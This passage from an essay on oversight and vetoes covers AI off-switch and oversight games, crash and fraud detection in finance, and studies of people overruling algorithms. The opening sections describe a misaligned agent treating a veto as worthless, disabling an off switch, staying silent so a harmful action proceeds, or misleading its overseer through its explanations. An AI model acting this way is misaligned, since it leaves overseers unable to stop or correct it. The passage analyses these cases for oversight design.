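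This does no harm if the AI learns what people really want. If it learns the wrong goal, it will treat the veto just as an AI built with that goal would. It will then judge the veto worthless just when the overseer needs it most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise a related limit of their model, in which the off switch is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

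### What happens after a veto

The off-switch game sets the value of the fallback, doing nothing, to 0. This is only a choice of units, since U can stand for the difference between acting and not acting, but it makes it easy to forget that doing nothing can lead to large losses. Hadfield-Menell's slides, *The Off Switch*, list the expense of turning an agent off among the ordinary engineering challenges of designing an off switch.

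Suppose that in the first example the fallback after each veto loses 20, perhaps because a factory has to stop. A perfect veto then yields an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so it is worth 3 instead of 5. If the overseer is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, the average is 7 − 30*e*, and the veto is worth having only if *e* is below 10 per cent, compared with 36 per cent when the fallback lost nothing. If the fallback loses 50, it is as bad as the harm it replaces, and even a perfect veto is worthless.

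Deciding whether to veto is harder still when the harm done by the fallback changes with circumstances, as the model of Garber and colleagues allows. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might propose cutting off one district for an hour. Vetoing the cut would do little harm on a mild evening, but on a very hot one it might black out the whole city. To tell whether a veto is safe, the overseer needs a forecast of the load on the grid, and the agent is the better forecaster. Vetoing is a different task from predicting only when the overseer knows roughly what will happen under the fallback. A bank's risk officer knows this when a trader proposes a purchase, because the effects of not buying are well understood, but not when asked to stop an emergency sale of shares in a falling market.

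Designers can often choose a better fallback than switching everything off. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use the status quo as the fallback. In their example, a robot suggests a new risotto recipe, and the human can keep using the best one they know. If the human wrongly vetoes the new recipe, they miss only the improvement it would have brought. The human in their model sometimes can't tell two similar options apart and picks at random, but these errors do little harm because the options are nearly equally good.

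A fallback can also let the work continue. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, simulated an agent crossing a grid along a route it had learned before lava covered part of the way. At each step the agent could ask for help or carry on, and an overseer could step in if asked. The overseer did not know where the agent was going, and replaced its move with a random one that avoided the lava. The pair learned to cooperate near the lava and leave each other alone elsewhere, and the agent completed its task without entering the lava.

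An overseer that chooses a replacement move, even at random, does slightly more than veto. Still, the simulation shows that an overseer may need to know very little about a task to prevent its disasters. The case was favourable because the overseer could recognise lava perfectly and the agent had learned to ask. Overman and Bayati then trained two language models to play the agent and the overseer in tasks such as managing access to a smart lock, and again reduced safety violations.

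### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human in the original game knows the action's value, but in practice the overseer and the agent may each have part of the answer. Garber and colleagues give the example of an AI that is about to run code to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

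| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average can rise to 7/4. Giving the human a veto over every action therefore lowers the average payoff by 3/4, even though the human is perfectly rational.

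The trouble arises because the human doesn't know which type of code the AI has. If the AI could tell them, the human could refuse both bad combinations, and the average would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. In general, Garber and colleagues show that an AI that can tell the human everything it has seen loses nothing by always asking. So a veto's value depends partly on how well the agent explains its proposals, which is a serious weakness if the agent has a reason to mislead.

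Giving the human more information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks under the best plan if the human knows only the first digit of the version number. If the human knows the full number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. This is an improvement if the human and the AI share the same goals, but a designer who counts how often an AI asks for approval could mistake it for a loss of control, or mistake a loss of control for an improvement.

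*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a case in which the overseer fails to use a veto that would have helped. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing. The operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent, so he or she estimates the expected value as 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

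In Tong's example, the operator would veto the grab only if they thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34 per cent. Asking for approval reduces the payoff by 100, and the robot expects the operator to say yes, so it doesn't ask even when it has found a hazard, and the stack will probably fall. If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the request would serve as a warning, and the operator would stop the grab. This understanding is worth 96 on average, after accounting for the loss from asking and for operators who don't mind the hazard.

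The agreement works because the robot's goal is to prevent the accident. A robot that aimed to let the grab go ahead would stay silent, and in both Tong's game and Overman and Bayati's, the human can't intervene unless the AI asks. An overseer who doubts the agent's goals needs a veto they can use without being asked, and evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

Over repeated rounds the operator can also learn from results. A bad bracket causes a fall or a dropped item in 90 per cent of attempts, and a sound shelf never does, so one accident reveals the problem. Learning from accidents is reasonable with a warehouse robot, but not with an action whose first failure would be a disaster.

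## Can people who cannot beat the market still spot crashes and frauds?

An investor who can't tell whether a share is too cheap or too expensive may still be able to tell that it is dangerous to own. Economists have studied two such dangers in detail, crashes and frauds. A crash happens publicly and doesn't require anyone to hide anything, whereas a fraud lasts only as long as someone inside the company can conceal it.

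### Crashes after a steep rise

Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify a stock market bubble in advance. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and argues that shares that have risen steeply do not go on to earn unusually low returns. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tested this claim on American industries from 1928 to 2012. They found 40 run-ups in which an industry's shares had returned at least 100 per cent over two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. The first was in car making in 1928 and the last was in coal in 2008.

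Fama was right about average returns. Over the two years after a run-up, the average industry returned 0 per cent, and so did the market. But 21 of the 40 industries crashed, meaning their shares fell by at least 40 per cent at some point in those two years. A randomly chosen American industry has only a 14 per cent chance of crashing in any two-year period.

The chance of a crash also rose with the size of the run-up. Greenwood and colleagues repeated the count with other thresholds and with data from 38 other countries.

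| Rise over two years, in total and relative to the market | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Foreign run-ups | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any industry at any time | – | 14% | – | 24% |

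Run-ups predicted crashes even among industries whose shares had been equally volatile. They also didn't make large further gains more likely, as they should have if a steep rise were just a sign that an industry's shares move a lot in both directions. The chance of beating Treasury bills by another 40 per cent over the next two years was 20 per cent after a 50 per cent run-up and 18 per cent after a 100 per cent run-up.

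Suppose a risk officer treats every 100 per cent run-up as a warning. In the American data, the odds of a crash are 14 to 86 in general and 21 to 19 after such a run-up. That is roughly a sevenfold increase, so the officer's hit rate is about seven times the false alarm rate. In the foreign data, the ratio is only about three.

### Why a fair price can still be dangerous

An industry can be risky and still fairly priced, like the $100 share that would probably gain $1 but might lose $9. Suppose investors want an industry's shares to return 8 per cent on average over two years, and everyone knows the shares have a 53 per cent chance of losing 40 per cent. The price is fair if the shares gain an average of 62 per cent in the other 47 per cent of cases, because 0.47 × 62 − 0.53 × 40 is about 8.

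The actual gains were smaller than in this example. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42 per cent over two years, trailing the market by 29 points. The other 19 gained 46 per cent, beating the market by 31 points. An investor who sold each industry after its run-up and bought the whole market instead would have earned almost the same average return across the 40 cases as one who kept the industries.

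A risk officer should be happy with that exchange. If a fund has to close when its holdings fall by 40 per cent, the officer has good reason to forbid putting all its money into an industry whose share prices have just doubled. Staying out costs the fund nothing on average, and the veto makes sense as long as the officer minds a large loss more than the typical investor does.

The fallback still matters, because the whole market lost an average of 13 per cent in the two years after the 21 run-ups that ended in crashes. A fund that moved its money from the industry into the market would have lost much less than if it had stayed, but it would have done better in Treasury bills.

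Refusing to own the shares is also much easier than betting against them. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later for less. On average, prices in the 21 crashes kept rising for six months after the run-up reached 100 per cent, and gained another 30 per cent. Computer hardware companies reached the threshold in March 1999, rose by another 113 per cent over the next 17 months and then fell by 68 per cent. Someone who sold $100 of these shares short in March 1999 would have been $113 down at the peak, and might have run out of money before the crash. An owner who sold at the same time would have missed the gains, but two years later the shares were 32 per cent below the sale price.

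Acting on a correct crash warning can still cost an investor money. Shares in precious metals companies reached the warning threshold in December 1979, more than doubled in the next nine months and then fell by 48 per cent. Two years after the warning, they were still 9 per cent above their price when they reached the threshold.

### How far to trust the pattern

Forty cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent. The 21 crashes come from only about eight periods, and five of the run-ups behind them reached the threshold in 1999 or 2000. Greenwood and colleagues chose a threshold of 100 per cent because it picks up most of the episodes that historians already call bubbles, and they describe such choices as somewhat arbitrary. The foreign data are a useful check, but many countries had the same booms at about the same time. Greenwood and colleagues also mention work by William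 Goetzmann, who found that crashes were only modestly more likely than usual after a whole national stock market had doubled in a year.

Another finding in the study makes it harder to separate spotting crashes from beating the market. Some run-ups showed warning signs at the time. Those that ended in crashes had tended to speed up in their second year, with share prices becoming more volatile and newer companies' shares rising fastest. In these run-ups, 34 per cent of companies had issued new shares, compared with 22 per cent in the run-ups that didn't crash. Neither heavy trading, which people often associate with bubbles, nor sales growth helped tell the two groups apart.

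Several of these signs predicted returns as well as crashes. Greenwood and colleagues tested 11 signs and corrected for the risk that some would seem to work by luck. In the American data, five still predicted an industry's returns over the next two years, but none predicted its returns relative to the market. In the foreign data, seven predicted returns relative to the market. An investor who combined the signs could have earned better returns over two years or more, though hardly ever over one year. But an investor in 1970 wouldn't have known which signs would work.

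Greenwood and colleagues conclude that bubbles can be identified by Fama's own standard. If they are right, prices did not fully reflect what a careful observer could know, and spotting the worst run-ups partly meant outpredicting the market. The simplest warning still holds, because a 100 per cent run-up made a crash much more likely even though it didn't predict lower average returns.

### Warnings of financial crises

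Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictable Financial Crises* that financial crises can be predicted. Hank Paulson and Tim Geithner, who each ran the US Treasury around the time of the 2008 crisis, have said that nobody can do this reliably. The researchers studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, using a list of crises in which banks suffered panic withdrawals or in which many banks failed and bank shares fell by more than 30 per cent.

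Their warning sign appears when lending growth over three years is in the top fifth of the sample and price growth over the same period is in the top third. The business test uses lending to businesses and share prices, and the household test uses lending to households and house prices. A country that meets the business test has a 45 per cent chance of a crisis within the next three years, and one that meets the household test has a 37 per cent chance. In normal times, when neither lending nor prices are growing fast, the chance is about 7 per cent.

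The results don't seem to depend much on hindsight. They were similar when Greenwood and colleagues set the thresholds using only data available at the time, and when they left out the 2008 crisis and everything after it. The United States met the household test from 2002 to 2006, so its policymakers had a warning before the crisis began in 2007.

They could also reasonably have tired of waiting for it. Most warnings were not followed by a crisis within three years, and 36 per cent of crises had no warning in the three years before them. Germany was far from either threshold in 2007 but had a crisis in 2008. Because so many other countries were overheating, a version of the model that counts them gave Germany a 37 per cent chance of a crisis within three years.

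A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more crises, so the best threshold for a government depends on what each mistake costs. If there is a 40 per cent chance of a crisis and acting would prevent it, acting is worthwhile on average as long as the crisis would cost more than one and a half times as much as a false alarm. Greenwood and colleagues conclude that never acting makes sense only if false alarms are extremely, perhaps implausibly, expensive. In practice a government might make banks hold more capital, which reduces the damage from a crisis but may not prevent it, so the case for acting is somewhat weaker than this calculation suggests.

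### How many frauds stay hidden

Frauds are much harder to count, because nobody knows how many were never found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) got around this by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. In 2001 Andersen audited roughly a fifth of large listed American companies, including Enron, an energy company that collapsed late that year in an accounting scandal. The scandal destroyed Andersen too, so its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to fear that these companies were also hiding fraud. Journalists and short sellers also began to scrutinize them.

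Andersen's fall was therefore a natural experiment. The researchers compared 353 of its former clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny could have exposed these frauds but not deterred them.

The estimate assumes that fraud had been equally common in both groups and that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. Let *F* be the share of companies committing fraud and *d* the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times. Fraud should then come to light at a share *F* of the former clients and a share *dF* of the other companies. Dividing the second share by the first gives *d*. For example, if fraud came to light at 6 per cent of the former clients and 2 per cent of the others, the normal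 detection rate would be one in three.

Dyck and colleagues made this comparison with four measures of misconduct:

| Measure | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections to published accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Lawsuits by shareholders alleging securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 52% |

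The paper's best estimate of the detection rate is 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. It uses only the first two measures, because those cover the problems a nervous new auditor is most likely to find. If the new scrutiny missed some frauds, the true detection rate is lower.

The most worrying assumption is the first, that fraud was as common among Andersen's clients as elsewhere. If it had been 1.5 times as common, the normal detection rate would be about 50 per cent instead of 33. But Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They also repeated the experiment for 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, and found that the rates of enforcement and corrected accounts were almost the same in both groups. Lawsuits were still more common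 among Andersen's former clients, but with only 53 cases the difference could easily be chance. If the scrutiny had merely brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, the former clients should have had fewer cases in these later years.

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that eventually came to light. If only a third of frauds come to light, the true figure is about 10 per cent, with a range from 7 to 14. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled the lawsuits before a court could decide whether anyone had meant to deceive. The range reflects only chance variation in the detection estimate, not the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. Using the 47 per cent detection rate for lawsuits gives about 7 per cent, which may be the safer figure.

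### Who finds the frauds

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales tried to find out who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case. The person who became famous for exposing a fraud was often not the first to do so. For example, the researchers credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

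In 30 per cent of cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152 cases, employees exposed 17 per cent, short sellers 14.5 per cent, and the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each. Auditors exposed about 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent, even though checking companies' accounts is a large part of both their jobs. Shareholders, who had the most money to lose, exposed only 3 per cent.

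Dyck and colleagues explain this pattern largely by who has access to information and who gains from speaking up. An employee may come across a fraud while doing an ordinary job, whereas a shareholder has to search for it in published accounts. American law also rewards people who expose fraud against the government with 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. This reward matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in that industry, compared with 14 per cent in others.

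Without such a reward, people who speak up are often worse off for it. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed as a result. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors of fraudulent companies who had not exposed anything. An overseer whose income depends on the party it oversees may therefore see a problem and not report it.

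Short sellers have the opposite incentive, since they profit when a company's shares fall. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, found that bets against companies that misreported their finances grew steadily over the 19 months before the misreporting became public, so some investors were suspicious early. The bets grew most when the misconduct was severe, and the misconduct was exposed sooner at companies with more of these bets. But the finding comes from companies that were eventually caught, so we can't know from it whether short sellers also noticed the frauds that stayed hidden.

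These short sellers could beat the market. Anyone who knows that a company has invented half its sales also knows that its shares are too expensive. An employee who has seen the false invoices therefore outpredicts the market about that one company, even if they have never bought a share and have no general skill at valuing companies. Crash warnings are different because they use prices that everyone can see, and the simplest of them doesn't show that the price is wrong.

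### Why concealed wrongdoing is harder to flag

The warning sign for financial crises appeared before 64 per cent of them, while only about a third of frauds came to light. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a crisis warning only has to show that trouble is likely, while exposing a fraud takes evidence about a particular company. The fraud figure also leaves out frauds that a company's own board stopped before anyone outside heard of them. Still, the crisis warnings came in advance, from a simple rule applied to public statistics. The fraud figure includes everything that auditors, regulators, journalists, employees and short sellers found, often years after the fraud began.

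A fairer comparison is with simple rules for spotting fraud from public accounts. One well-known score, developed by Messod Beneish, is based on signs such as customers' unpaid bills growing faster than sales. According to Dyck and colleagues, a later model based on it flagged 71 per cent of the most important accounting violations in data not used to build it. That is a good hit rate, though it covers only violations that were eventually caught. False alarms are the bigger problem. In 1998 to 2000, about 60 per cent of the large companies in the Andersen study scored above the original threshold for suspicion. If 10 per cent of companies were committing fraud and the score flagged all of them, only one in six flagged companies would be guilty. By comparison, a crash followed a 100 per cent run-up more than half the time.

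Anyone can see that an industry's shares have doubled, but executives decide what goes into their company's accounts. They can also cheat in ways that nobody is looking for. Before 2005 few people realised that some companies were backdating share options, pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the price was low. Researchers later estimated that executives or directors at about 12 per cent of listed companies had received options on the day of the month when the share price was lowest.

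Accurate accounts can still leave out wrongdoing. The auction house Sotheby's agreed with its rival Christie's to fix prices, and shareholders sued because Sotheby's had not told them that much of its revenue depended on the agreement. An auditor could have checked every figure in Sotheby's accounts and correctly found no errors, but that would not have shown that the company had done nothing wrong.

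The Andersen experiment gives some reason for optimism about overseers. The new auditors, journalists and short sellers were not much cleverer in 2002 than in 2000, but they looked harder and were more afraid of missing something. By the best estimate, they found about three times as much fraud at Andersen's former clients as they normally would have. Fund managers also made better selling decisions on days when a company's earnings announcement drew their attention.

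However, people who spot a problem cannot always stop it. The SEC received six substantive complaints about the fund manager Bernard Madoff, who ran one of the largest frauds in history, but it failed to act on them, and the people who complained had no power to stop him themselves.

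## What happens when people overrule a better predictor?

If a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. The psychologist Paul Meehl used this example in the 1950s to explain when a person should overrule a statistical prediction, although he had found that simple formulas usually predict behaviour at least as well as experts do. The formula may predict better than you on most evenings, but it isn't efficient relative to you on this one, because you know a decisive fact that it leaves out.

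A broken leg is rare and hard to mistake for anything else. Meehl warned that people would treat much weaker facts as if they were broken legs. Researchers can now check how often this happens, because courts, employers and other organisations give their staff predictions and let staff overrule them.

### Bail judges and a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges chose whether to release each defendant until trial or keep them in jail, and by law could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm added up points for facts such as age and earlier arrests, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16 per cent. The judges also saw details the algorithm didn't use,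 including a full description of the charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from the officer who prepared the report.

Judges could reject the recommendation for any reason. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

A judge may overrule the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did, which has nothing to do with how well she predicts. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores.

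The harder problem is that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if free. Angelova and colleagues got around this because cases reached the judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants, but some released nearly all of them and others released far fewer. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who misbehaved. They extended a line through these points to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate how many would have misbehaved if the judges had released them all. For all defendants together, the estimate was 14.7 per cent. Repeating this with other risk-score cutoffs showed how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

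About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the standard error is 14 percentage points. About 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, so luck alone doesn't explain their results.

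Only some of these decisions resemble vetoes. Detaining someone whom the algorithm recommended releasing is a veto, with jail as the fallback, but releasing someone it recommended detaining is the opposite. Angelova and colleagues scored both kinds together, though their figures allow a rough estimate for the vetoes alone. The judges released 88 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and about 14.4 per cent of those released misbehaved. The estimated misbehaviour rate for everyone recommended for release, including those detained, is 13.8 per cent. So the 12 per cent whom the judges detained would have misbehaved only about 9.4 per cent of the time, since 0.88 × 14.4 + 0.12 × 9.4 = 13.8.

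That gives the judges' vetoes a hit rate of about 8 per cent and a false alarm rate of about 13 per cent. The calculation is fragile, because raising the 13.8 by one point would raise the 9.4 by about eight points. But it provides no evidence that the people whose release the judges vetoed were more dangerous than those they released.

### What the better judges did differently

The researchers divided the judges into those who very probably did worse than the algorithm and those with a better chance of beating it. The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. The groups didn't clearly differ in years of experience, politics or legal training, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

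The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions using only the facts the algorithm used, so it captured the judges' habits but not the effect of anything else they noticed about a case. The better judges outperformed their model, so the other things they noticed must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than theirs and would have done better by sticking to their habits.

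The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts risk well. They were more willing to release people when the reporting officer had noted a specific danger, which does predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

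The weaker judges also became stricter after hearing the case of a defendant who had just been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the drop reached about 12 points two shifts after the case. The better judges hardly reacted. Across all judges, most of the additional people detained were ones the algorithm rated as low risk, and misconduct among those released barely changed.

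An overseer whose job is to prevent disasters may start blocking harmless actions right after hearing about a disaster, even if those actions have nothing to do with it.

Part of the better judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they set on release rather than from prediction. They were about 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and about 13 points more likely to require supervision. If these conditions prevented some misconduct, the judges did better partly by changing the terms of release, which a veto doesn't allow.

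The algorithm in this study was also simple enough to work out on paper. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90 to 95 per cent when the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same facts.

### Hiring managers and sales forecasters

Employers have the same problem as courts when a manager's impression of an applicant disagrees with a test. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies hiring for routine work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired.

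Staff in these jobs often leave within a few months, after weeks of paid training, so Hoffman and colleagues judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Among people who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the companies adopted the test. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for all applicants' scores. In the companies that measured output per hour, exceptions didn't go with higher output either, so the managers weren't giving up longer stays to get faster workers.

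If managers made exceptions only when they knew something important that the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better staff. The result doesn't mean every exception was a mistake. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down appears to have ignored the test. A manager who rejects a green applicant also has to pick someone else, which is harder than just vetoing a choice.

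People who forecast sales have a better record of overruling software. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain, where staff could adjust their software's forecasts. At the three non-retailers, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points.

Large adjustments helped much more than small ones, and downward adjustments much more than upward ones. More than a third of the upward adjustments moved the forecast in the wrong direction. If the three companies had allowed only downward adjustments, their average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

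Fildes and Goodwin think that large adjustments work because most forecasters make them only when they have reliable information. A forecaster who makes a big change and gets it wrong may have to explain it to senior managers. Staff often seemed to make small changes to show that they were doing their job. Upward changes reflected optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged.

People can also invent a reason for a change very easily. Fildes and Goodwin retell a story about Bloomberg's news channel, which attributed a rise in the price of US government bonds in December 2003 to the capture of Saddam Hussein. Half an hour later the price fell, and the channel gave the same explanation.

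Banning upward adjustments is the closest these studies come to limiting people to a veto. The ban would have worked because the forecasters' worst mistakes were mostly in one direction. The researchers knew this only after comparing the forecasts with actual sales. A veto also works in only one direction, but the judges' objections in that direction were apparently no better than chance.

Later evidence casts some doubt on the idea that large adjustments rest on good information. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, but there was little evidence that forecasters made good use of facts the software lacked. Forecasters seemed to be responding to irrelevant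 cues.

### When the score itself is wrong

Child-welfare staff in one American county faced something closer to a real broken-leg case. They answered calls about possible abuse or neglect and decided whether a social worker should visit the family. A computer model gave each call a risk score, but for a time the software miscalculated some facts about families' past contact with child welfare, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong.

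*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores staff had seen with the correct ones. Staff were good at spotting families whose scores were too low, and were more likely to send a social worker to them. The visits supported these decisions. Social workers accepted for services more than half of the visited families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with only 21 per cent of all the families they investigated after the county introduced the tool.

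The staff could catch the model's mistakes without being better than it at predicting abuse. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out in a summary of the study that they could look up the correct history in their own data systems. A good predictor with bad inputs can make mistakes that a much weaker one can catch, if the weaker one has another source for the same facts. It also helped that the staff had the authority to act on what they found. If the county had let the score decide automatically, families with wrongly low scores would have gone without a visit.

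The outcome measure is imperfect because a social worker's decision to offer services is also a human judgement, and could share some of the call staff's mistakes.

### Experiments with people and AI

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know the right answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

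On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When the AI was better than the person, letting the person decide produced results 0.54 standard deviations worse than using the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone.

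Vaccaro and colleagues describe one team's experiments that illustrate both results. The team used the same set-up for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both of these. On the hotel reviews, people were right about 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, people were right about 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

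By that reasoning, an overseer will tend to object in the wrong cases, because the overseer is by definition the weaker party. AI systems have improved a lot since mid-2023, so people would now probably be the weaker party in more of these tasks.

However, the experiments gave people little chance to get better at overruling the predictor. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that reported these experiments. In a typical study, each person worked through about 30 cases in one session and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions in which people did find out.

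With this feedback, the combination did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better party alone, and without it 0.17 worse, though neither figure clearly differs from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 when people got feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. Berger and colleagues think people can use feedback to learn which explanations to believe.

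The evidence for this is still thin. The gain of 0.30 rests on only 24 results, and its plausible range includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. In three studies with records of every answer, people learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, at least when they had useful signals to learn from. So feedback may help weaker overseers mainly by teaching them to object less often.

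Designers can also encourage people to overrule an algorithm more selectively. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked people to make 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants, with recommendations from one of several algorithms. People did best with an algorithm whose design assumed that they would follow advice only when unsure. They outperformed both people without help and the best algorithm by itself.

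### From overrides to vetoes

All of these people could do more than veto, and most used their power far more often than a veto-holder should. The judges went against the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases, and the forecasters changed about 75 per cent of forecasts. In the earlier example, where one proposal in 10,000 was harmful, an overseer had to be about ten times as likely to block a harmful action as a harmless one. Someone who blocks 13 per cent of harmless actions, as the judges seem to have done, can't reach that ratio even by blocking every harmful one.

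Overseers therefore need to keep their vetoes for something like a broken leg. But poor average accuracy doesn't prove that they are failing. The fourth company in Fildes and Goodwin's study was a retailer whose upward adjustments raised the average error from 32 to 65 per cent. Its forecasters, however, were often estimating how much stock the shops needed so that they would almost never run out, rather than predicting sales. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550.

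That could have been sensible caution, but the retailer had never worked out how often running out of stock was acceptable, or checked whether it was holding too much. An overseer who defends false alarms as caution has to do this kind of calculation.

The bail study has a related gap, because it can't show whether the judges prevented a few murders. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. But to be conservative, they used the lowest available cost within each category, so a murder counted the same as an assault. They also got similar results when they counted only arrests for violent crimes, which is some evidence that the judges weren't sacrificing general accuracy to prevent the worst cases.

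Bail law also denied judges an advantage that many overseers have. Alice could judge a hotel better than her assistant because she knew what she wanted, but the judges could consider only the risk that the algorithm was already predicting. The judges' results are good evidence about overruling an agent that shares the overseer's goals, where the argument from markets was already strongest, but much weaker evidence about overruling an agent with other goals. None of these algorithms had goals, so none had a reason to hide its mistakes. For example, the faulty child-welfare software left the correct records where the staff could find them.

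Fildes and Goodwin advise companies to require a recorded reason for every forecast adjustment, and to review large errors to learn from them. In their survey, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. The same rule would suit vetoes, because having to write down the decisive fact may help an overseer notice when they don't have one.

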